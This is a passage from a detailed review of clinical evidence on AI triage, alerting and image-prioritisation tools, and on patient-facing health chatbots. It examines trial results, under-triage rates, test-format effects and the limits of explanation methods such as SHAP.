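Two studies of another Epic product, the Epic Deterioration Index, suggest that the response to a score matters as much as the score itself. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used the alarm's threshold as a natural experiment. A patient who scored 66 was almost as ill as one who scored 64, but only the higher score set off the alarm, after which the nurse and doctor were supposed to confer and work through a checklist. Crossing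 the threshold lowered the risk of an escalation, such as an emergency team call or a transfer to intensive care, by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The Hospitalist notes that the intervention did not reduce mortality.

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey sent the alarm directly to its emergency response teams. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, whose death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Response teams attended 37.5% of these hospital stays, up from 25.3%, so staff did act differently. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the hospitals trained staff at the same time. The raw percentages imply a 24% drop in the odds of death. Adjusting for risk reduced this to 18%, so the later patients were already somewhat less ill by the recorded measures.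 A senior researcher credited the result to "the partnership around the algorithm".

### Eleven minutes in stroke care

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can sometimes pull it out through a catheter. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts. Notification software analyzes the CT scan of the arteries and sends an alert to the stroke team's phones if it detects a blockage, while clinicians read the scan as usual.

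*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* tested the detection software in a cluster-randomized trial, which randomizes groups such as hospitals instead of individual patients. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the procedure started 11 minutes sooner with the software.

Observational studies tend to report larger time reductions. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a reduction of 23 minutes, and *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a before-and-after study that found a reduction of 15 minutes. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, but it compares the two years before July 2020 with the two years after, so the pandemic fell mostly in the second period.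 One of its authors works for the software's maker. A hospital planning its own service should start from an estimated reduction of 11 minutes.

The trial counted only the 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. It would have left out anyone whose blockage was missed by the software and not noticed by anyone else in time to operate. The result therefore shows how much faster treatment became for the people who got it, but not whether anyone missed the chance to be treated.

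### MASAI and the second radiologist

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomized 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of that help.

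Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's 2026 position paper. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

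*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, according to ReachMD. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of the interval was an 18% increase.

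ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. But the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced them at all. What the trial did establish is still valuable: a screening program can cut reading by nearly half without a large rise in missed cancers.

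Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the gain therefore depends on whether those extra cancers mattered. The expert panel thinks they did, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Nobody yet knows the effect on deaths.

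A screening program that buys the software today may also get a different version from the one used in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was nearly unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The additional cancers that the newer version would send to a second reader are therefore ones that radiologists already find.

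### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some radiologists want software to go further and report normal chest X-rays by itself. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues for this in the United Kingdom, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Under its proposal, the doctor who ordered the X-ray could still ask for a radiologist's opinion.

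MASAI gives little support for leaving low-scoring mammograms to software alone, because a radiologist still read every one. The trial removed only the second reader for these mammograms, which is a smaller change than having no radiologist read them.

The accuracy studies are also easy to misread. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested one product on 522 X-rays from an English hospital group in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*. Five of the seven researchers worked for the product's maker, Qure.ai. Their main measure was the negative predictive value, the share of X-rays called normal that are normal. But 458 of the 522 were normal, so software that called every X-ray normal would have scored 88%. Only the 64 abnormal X-rays could reveal a miss, and even if the software had caught all 64, its true miss rate could still have been nearly 5%.

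*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 evidence assessment, puts the share of abnormal chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. If 5% were abnormal and the software detected 98% of those, it would clear 10 abnormal X-rays in every 10,000 it processed. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen without the software. Radiologists also miss abnormalities, and an X-ray that waits a month to be read doesn't help the patient during that time. A fair trial would compare the software with the service patients actually get, and follow the cleared patients long enough for missed cancers to appear.

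### A missed scan at the back of the queue

Software that reorders a queue pushes back any scan it wrongly leaves unflagged, as in the earlier example of the 54-minute delay, even though reordering looks safer than clearing scans.

*Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* models the radiologist's list as a queue in which every flagged scan goes ahead of every unflagged one. In the simplest version, one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random and take similar times to read. Let W be the average wait in order of arrival, u the share of her time that she spends reading, and f the share that goes to flagged scans. Standard queueing theory then gives:

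- average wait for a flagged scan: W × (1 − u) / (1 − f)
- average wait for an unflagged scan: W / (1 − f)

If W is 60 minutes, u is 90% and f is 20%, flagged scans wait 7.5 minutes and unflagged ones 75. A patient whose brain bleed the software detects waits 52.5 minutes less than before, and one whose bleed it misses waits 15 minutes longer. With 90% sensitivity, out of 100 patients with bleeds, 90 wait a total of 4,725 minutes less and 10 wait a total of 150 minutes longer, so the reordering is very beneficial on average, though not harmless.

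The average doesn't show what happens on a busy night. Suppose the list is empty at 6 p.m., 12 scans arrive each hour, and the radiologist can read ten. By 2 a.m., 16 scans are waiting when another arrives with a bleed that the software has missed. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, she will reach it in 96 minutes. If three of the 12 hourly arrivals are flagged and go first, she can read only seven unflagged scans an hour, and the patient waits about 137 minutes.

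Missed bleeds can wait even longer if the software ranks every scan by its score instead of sorting scans into two groups. A missed bleed with a very low score then stays behind every new scan with a higher one. Nobody reads it until the rest of the list is done, which on this night means after the day staff arrive. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated a university hospital's chest X-ray list and warned that missed cases could wait dangerously long for this reason. A hospital can limit the delay by setting a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the top whatever its score. Letting doctors phone to have a scan read at once also helps, because a doctor who has seen the patient may be worried even when the scan's score is low.

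For image-sorting software to help, the patients it moves up the queue also have to benefit. In the LungIMPACT trial, five English hospital groups used software to prioritize suspicious chest X-rays on randomly chosen days. On the other days, radiologists saw the software's findings only when they reviewed the X-ray, according to the ISRCTN trial registry. The trial therefore tested the effect of reordering separately from the software's help with reading X-rays.

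When software prioritized X-rays, radiologists reported them in a median of 34 hours instead of 47, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 13 hours saved on reporting were about 1% of the 46 days. Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* attributes the result to later delays in CT scans and clinic appointments. The researchers concluded that hospitals should not use the software to reorder X-rays in this setting, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*.

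Reordering scans is more likely to help when treatment can start as soon as someone reads them. The 2026 radiology review cites a hospital where the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19 with AI, though that study was not randomized.

### Why images are easier to check than acuity

Image-sorting software is easier to test than acuity tools because a stored mammogram doesn't change. Researchers can run two versions of a program on the same images, as the Norwegian comparison did, and any difference in results comes from the software. An acuity tool's output depends on what a nurse asked and typed, and the patient may be sicker 20 minutes later. Alarms are even harder to test because their input keeps changing. At Michigan, Epic's new sepsis model made a median of 93 predictions per patient. Its area under the curve was 0.82 when the researchers judged whole hospital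 stays but 0.75 when they judged each prediction over the next four hours.

Researchers can also check image-sorting software against outcomes that its score can't change, such as whether a biopsy shows that a lump is cancer. A triage level, by contrast, can influence whether a patient is admitted to intensive care. But doctors take biopsies only from patients whose scans look suspicious, so researchers in MASAI needed two years of follow-up to find the cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

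When a radiologist reads every scan later, she also creates a steady record of the software's errors. A nurse's triage level rarely gets such a review. If software clears X-rays by itself, the hospital loses this record and would have to pay radiologists to reread a sample.

### Which systems gave reasons

| System | What staff received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN sepsis alarm | An alert from a rule they could check at the bedside | Fewer deaths (randomized) |
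| CONCERN | A colored icon, with details on request | Fewer deaths (randomized), though the count may overstate it |
| Epic Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas | A text with the main reason for the alarm, according to Becker's Hospital Review | Fewer deaths (before and after) |
| Stroke notification | An alert about a scan they could look at | Treatment 11 minutes sooner (randomized) |
| MASAI | A score, and help with detection | No large rise in missed cancers, with 44% less reading (randomized) |
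| LungIMPACT | Highlighted abnormalities | No faster diagnosis (randomized) |

These results don't suggest that the systems with clearer reasons did better. They don't rule it out either, because each trial compared a whole system with no system or with a delayed version. To measure what the reasons added, researchers would need another group of clinicians who got the same alarm without the reasons.

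A stroke doctor needs the software's reasons less than a ward nurse does, because when it flags a blocked artery, she can check the artery on the scan. A nurse who gets a red icon has no single place to look, so a reason such as "breathing rate rising since noon" could save her time by showing her what to check first. But reasons usually come with alarms, so they rarely help patients the software misses. Protection for those patients comes from measuring the system's miss rate and from staff who keep checking patients it hasn't flagged.

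## Results of systems that advise patients directly

Patients who use a chatbot at home have no nurse who might notice what it misses. They supply the information themselves, usually can't check the answer, and decide alone whether to follow it. Regulators may not have reviewed the software. Researchers have mostly tested these systems on vignettes, which are short written descriptions of invented patients. Vignette scores measure how well the software handles a complete description, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens to the people who use it.

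In a June survey by the health research firm KFF, 29% of American adults said they used AI tools for health information each month, nearly double the share two years earlier (The Star, *Using AI for healthcare advice*, 2026).

### ChatGPT Health and developing emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 960 triage decisions, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, which differed in the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative made a remark, and whether there was an obstacle to care,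 such as poor insurance. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that patients could safely monitor at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

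The 52% under-triage rate comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, all of which concern either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%, but this is no better as an estimate for real emergencies, because it also depends on which conditions the researchers picked. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on five emergencies, including sepsis and an ectopic pregnancy, and both got all five right.

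The 16 variations don't help much with this problem. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2026), which the journal published with the study, objects that the chatbot was not really tested 960 times if the variations hardly affected its answers. The study is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled two developing emergencies, but weak evidence about how often it misses emergencies in general.

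When the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels for a vignette, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark from a friend or relative, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and in 3.3% without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) for these vignettes, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. That figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, while the counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Some remarks raised a false alarm instead of playing the symptoms down, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. Where there was one correct level, remarks had no significant effect on under-triage.

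### Advice to wait that named the danger

The chatbot had to explain each answer in plain language. In several of the emergencies it missed, its explanation included the fact that should have identified the case as an emergency.

One vignette describes a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. A blood test shows slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The system under-triaged 13 of the 16 variants of this vignette.

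In the ketoacidosis case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes is thirsty and nauseated. Some explanations correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis and warned that it could get worse, but still advised waiting for an appointment. The study's supplementary tables show that this happened in 5 of 16 responses when the vignette included blood results and in none of 16 when it gave only symptoms. Several of the explanations described normal results, such as potassium, as reassuring. The numbers are small, but adding blood results doesn't seem to have made the advice safer.

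A triage nurse who read either explanation would probably catch the error, because she knows that ketoacidosis is an emergency even when it is mild. A patient who doesn't know this may find the same explanation careful and balanced. The diagnosis is correct, and nothing in the explanation would lead her to doubt the wrong advice that comes with it.

A chatbot's stated confidence wouldn't help a patient recognize under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each system to rate its confidence along with its recommendation. About 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged.

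A separate safeguard also behaved in a way users could not have predicted. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line when someone mentions suicidal thoughts. In a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results.

### Did the test format cause the errors?

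OpenAI told the UK medical magazine Pulse that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which it continuously updates. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency*, OpenAI also said it designed the product for ongoing conversations in which users can add context. The study's prompt ruled that out by instructing the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

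Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real patients give messier and less complete descriptions. That is plausible, but real patients can also answer follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a vignette.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format affected the results. They ran the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had the vignettes rewritten as a patient might type them, and let the models answer freely in some conditions. Two language models then converted the free answers into the four levels. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes that the 52% was based on.

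| Message | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter | 21% |

The same models therefore missed between a sixth and a half of the same emergencies. In the row with 50%, every answer that counted as under-triage advised medical care the same day. For the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. This advice counted as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours".

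Whether such an answer is a failure depends on what the patient has at home and what she does next, which a single-message test can't show. A patient who has test strips and follows the instructions may reach the hospital within the hour, but one who reads "see a doctor today" and waits for the clinic to call back could lose most of a day.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, the format had the opposite effect. Three of five models each recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 free-text answers, but in at most 6 of 25 when they had to choose a lettered option. A test that uses only one format can therefore make a chatbot look much safer or much more dangerous than it is.

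Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question whether the asthma case is an emergency when the vignette gives only symptoms. The physician who checked their results didn't think it was. That is one doctor's opinion against that of three others and the guidelines they cite, but it shows that some of the measured "errors" are disagreements among clinicians.

The format doesn't explain everything, though. With the original prompt and the blood results included, ChatGPT Health got the asthma vignette wrong, while the six later models correctly chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. This suggests that ChatGPT Health had a real weakness in January 2026 that other systems could avoid.

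OpenAI has since released newer models. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs and missed referrals in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other physicians. The evaluation is OpenAI's own. It rates written answers, so it can't show whether the people who read them went to the hospital.

### Where people and chatbots went wrong together

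Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people as well as models. They asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, decide what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

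| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information got lost both when users described their symptoms and after the chatbot had given a useful answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, though they nearly always found one when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. The chatbot typically suggested about two conditions. Only a third of the suggestions were correct, and users were hardly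 better than chance at picking the right one.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from 95% to under 35% was in naming the condition. The second column, which covers the level of care, matters more for triage. Even with complete information, the models chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time, so better communication alone would not have made them reliable.

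Bean and colleagues collected their data in the fall of 2024, and OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the version of ChatGPT they used is out of date. The objection is fair for the second column, because a model that judges urgency better can give better advice. It is less convincing for the first column, because the old models could already identify the conditions, and more medical knowledge would have done little for people who left out symptoms or picked the wrong suggestion. A model that asks good questions might help these people more. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text tests, 37% of the answers from later models included a direct question to the patient, but those tests ended before anyone could reply.

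Testing a system on thousands of simulated conversations costs a vendor almost nothing, but it can't replace a test with people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the real participants, and the scenarios that were difficult for the simulated patients were often not the ones that were difficult for people.

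In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on both studies, the patient-safety expert Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for triage at all. Neither study fully supports this advice. Bean and colleagues found that participants with a chatbot judged urgency no worse than those without one, which suggests that patients would gain nothing by switching from a chatbot to a search engine. They might gain a lot by calling a nurse instead, but the researchers didn't test that.

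A hypothetical example shows how an accurate chatbot can still do harm. Suppose 100 people have an emergency, and a chatbot recommends the hospital to 90% of those who describe their symptoms fully. If 80 people do so, it recommends the hospital to 72 of them. The other 20 leave out something important, and only 8 of them are told to go, so 80 people in total get the right advice. If a fifth of those 80 ignore it and the 20 who got the wrong advice stay home, 64 people go to the hospital. That is nine more than without the chatbot if 55 had already planned to go, but six fewer if 70 had, even though the chatbot is equally accurate in both cases.

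### Under-triage of 2% or 17.2% in primary care

Older symptom checkers, which follow fixed rules, have been tested more with real patients, though still not much. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for prospective studies in real primary care up to November 2025 and found four, none of which tested machine learning or generative AI.

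Under-triage in these studies ranged from 2% to 17.2%. The researchers counted different things, so these figures don't show that the tool with the highest rate was eight times as dangerous as the one with the lowest.

| Country | What counted as under-triage | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Any level less urgent than the nurse chose | 17.2% (151 of 877) |
| Netherlands | No call to a doctor advised, although a telephone nurse advised one | 11% (14 of 126) |
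| Canada | A missed urgent case that could have led to harm | 2% (9 of 581) |

The Finnish researchers also found 21 cases (2.4%) in which the nurse wanted urgent care but the tool recommended non-urgent care or self-care. This is close to the Canadian rate, so most of the apparent difference between the two tools comes from how under-triage was defined. A buyer who compares two vendors' under-triage rates without checking the definitions could easily choose the worse product.

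The fourth study, from the United States, compared the tool's advice with whether people went to an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Only 16 people did, and the tool had not flagged two of them as emergencies.

None of the four studies assessed adverse events. The Finnish researchers reviewed their 21 cases individually and found none in which safety was compromised, but no study followed patients over the longer term. In three of the studies, an answer counted as correct if it matched a nurse's or doctor's judgment, so a tool that repeated a clinician's mistake would have been marked correct. The Dutch comparison covered only 126 of 4,456 app users, and those 126 may not have been typical.

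Ashour and colleagues found that symptom checkers for patients generally favor sensitivity over specificity, which makes sense when no nurse is involved. But 60% of the Dutch users who got overly urgent advice intended to follow it, so a cautious app can send many people to a clinic unnecessarily.

Health services are adopting these systems before better evidence is available. Patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests to general practices in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. In 2026, the National Health Service announced a national rollout of AI triage through its app. According to Alamoudi and colleagues, no one had yet published a prospective evaluation of the rollout's safety or fairness.

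### What patients planned and what they did

Most studies of symptom checkers measure only what patients say they will do. A study by Cotte and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2026, also used health records to see what patients actually did. The participants were adults in Portugal who used the Ada app through CUF, the country's largest private healthcare network. Before and after the app's assessment, they reported what care they planned to seek. A blinded panel of physicians rated whether the care was appropriate.

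Ada Health (2026), the app's maker, reports that three in five patients changed their behavior and that the share who received appropriate care more than doubled. The company's *Care utilization* reports that 38.5% of patients who had planned an emergency visit chose less urgent care after a single assessment.

Tracking real visits is a large improvement on using vignettes. But as with the before-and-after results for TriageGO, it is hard to tell how much of the change the software caused, because people also change their plans without an app, for instance when a stomach ache fades overnight.

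The 38.5% figure also doesn't measure safety. Suppose 1,000 people plan an emergency visit and 385 of them choose less urgent care after using the app. If 380 of those have minor problems, the app has spared them a long wait and freed up space for others. But if the other five have a blocked artery or a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, they get worse at home, and the average appropriateness of care could still rise sharply.

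The point at which people use an app may matter as much as how good the app is. *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* tested the Ada app in the waiting room of a British general practice. Of 494 respondents, 86% said the app would not have changed what they did next. They had already come to the practice, so they had less reason to reconsider than someone still at home.

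### Chatbots with real patients in late 2026

Real patients are beginning to use the newest chatbots, usually with a doctor nearby. In a study published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviewed 98 patients of a Boston primary care clinic up to five days before their appointments. Doctors watched every conversation live. In more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

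Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance. That is reassuring, but 98 conversations are too few to rule out a serious problem. If 3% of all conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98. The study also had no comparison group, took place at one hospital, and was funded by Google's parent company.

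Every patient who used AMIE already had an appointment, so AMIE did not decide who would be seen. A mistake about urgency would have delayed care by at most a few days, and a doctor was there to notice it. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026) describes a much larger, nationwide Google study of a chatbot for everyday symptoms. The study focuses on diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee correct advice, as the ketoacidosis answers showed.

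The Boston doctors corrected or added to as many as six of the 98 conversations, though some of the changes may have been trivial. If the same patients had used the chatbot alone at home, nobody would have made those changes, and the patients could not have known that anything was missing.

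## What an explanation of a triage recommendation can show

An 84-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a cough. His oxygen saturation is 86%, and the triage software estimates a 26% risk that he will need critical care. The nurse may know general facts about the software, such as whose records the developers used, how many critically ill patients it misses, and that it performs worse for people over 80. She may also see, next to the estimate, that most of the extra risk comes from his oxygen level and the rest from his age.

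Only an explanation of this particular output can show why this man's risk is 26% and not 6%, because the training data, tested performance and known limits are the same for every patient. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* calls this a local explanation, and an explanation of how the whole model works a global one. Developers can produce local explanations in several ways, all of which leave something out.

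### Dividing the risk among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs. SHAP is one of the most common methods in medical AI, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the rule is to add the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the prediction, and average each input's changes over every possible order.

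For an input i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the predicted risk when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

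If the model uses only age and oxygen, the man's score depends on four predictions.

| What is known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Old age only | 8% |
| Low oxygen only | 14% |
| Both | 26% |

Two inputs can come in only two orders, so each fraction is ½.

- Age: ½ × (8 − 4) + ½ × (26 − 14) = 8 points
- Oxygen: ½ × (14 − 4) + ½ × (26 − 8) = 14 points

The two shares add up to 22 points, the rise from 4% to 26%. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive division has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the prediction, missing inputs get a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to make that input matter more.

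The nurse would see only the 8 points for old age and the 14 for low oxygen, not the full calculation. Old age alone adds 4 points and low oxygen alone adds 10, so the remaining 8 of the 22 points appear only when a patient has both. The formula splits those 8 points equally between the two factors, a convention that *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticizes. A simpler model that always added 8 points for old age and 14 for low oxygen would give this man the same score and the same explanation. But it would give a young patient with low oxygen 18%, while the original model gives 14%. The nurse therefore can't infer from one patient's explanation how the software will treat another.

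The shares also depend on how the software treats an unknown input. Most models can't run with the oxygen field empty, so the software fills it with values from other patients, and someone has to choose which patients. The 4% starting point is the risk of an average patient. If the developers instead compared the man with a typical 84-year-old with normal oxygen, the starting point would be 8%, oxygen would get all 18 remaining points, and age would get none. Lundberg and Lee's proof doesn't show which comparison is right, because it applies only after someone has chosen one.

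Filling in values can also create impossible patients. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, so explaining a score for a pregnant 28-year-old may involve running the model on pregnant 84-year-olds, for whom its predictions are meaningless. Another difficulty is that the number of combinations doubles with each added input, from four with two inputs to more than a million with 20. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are hard to compute in general, though they can be computed efficiently for some types of model. Software therefore often shows an approximation.

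*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions like these. It cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. It also cites a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements all at once. A hospital should at least ask the vendor which patients the software uses for comparison.

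### The badly placed probe

Suppose the man's hands are cold, the probe has slipped, and his oxygen is really 96%. The software would still attribute 14 points to low oxygen, and the numbers 8 and 14 would be the same as for a man with failing lungs. The explanation would be entirely faithful, because faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output, and the false reading did produce it.

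The explanation is still useful. It shows the nurse that the score depends heavily on the oxygen reading, and the risk would fall to 8% if that reading were normal, so she has a reason to check the probe first. She gets no such prompt about facts that nobody entered. If the software has no field for a patient's last period, even a faithful explanation of its output won't mention a possible ectopic pregnancy.

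### What would have changed the level

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the patient's data that would have changed the result, such as a heart rate above 110 in the earlier example. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that doctors may find these explanations particularly useful because they are closer to how people reason. The software finds such changes by rerunning the model, but the changes it finds also depend on the cut-off.

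| Cut-off for level 2 | What would move the man to level 3 |
|---|---|
| 5% | Normal oxygen and a younger age together |
| 10% | Normal oxygen |
| 20% | Either one |

The Shapley shares are 8 and 14 in every row. With a cut-off of 5%, a nurse who read that low oxygen was the main contributor might reasonably think it had put the man at level 2, but he would be at level 2 even with a normal reading, so the slipped probe would make no difference to his level.

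With a cut-off of 20%, two explanations are equally true, and the software or its designer has to choose which one to show. With 20 inputs, a model may have dozens of true explanations. None of these explanations is advice about treatment. Giving the man oxygen would raise the reading and lower his score, but it wouldn't cure his pneumonia.

### Similar patients and heat maps

Software can also show the nurse a few past patients similar to the current one and what happened to them. It finds them by measuring the distance between records, so somebody has to decide how many years' difference in age counts as much as a one-point difference in oxygen saturation. These cases only illustrate the score unless the model used them to calculate it.

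A handful of cases can also mislead by chance. If the man's true risk is 26%, there is a 22% chance that none of five equally ill patients needed critical care. The nurse would then see five reassuring stories next to a worrying risk estimate, and many people would find the stories more convincing than the estimate.

For scans, developers usually use heat maps, which color the parts of an image that most affected the output. A heat map shows which pixels mattered but not how the model used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph in which the heat map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the one for "flute". On a brain scan, a heat map that highlights a suspicious spot could mean that the software detected a bleed or that it mistook a harmless calcium deposit for one.

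Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a comparison of seven heat-map methods with human experts on ten conditions visible on chest X-rays. The maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the abnormality, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. A map that misses the abnormality may be a poor map, or it may accurately show that the model relied on something else. Heat maps can also be unstable. According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, slight noise in a heart tracing can move the highlighted area a long way while the prediction stays the same.

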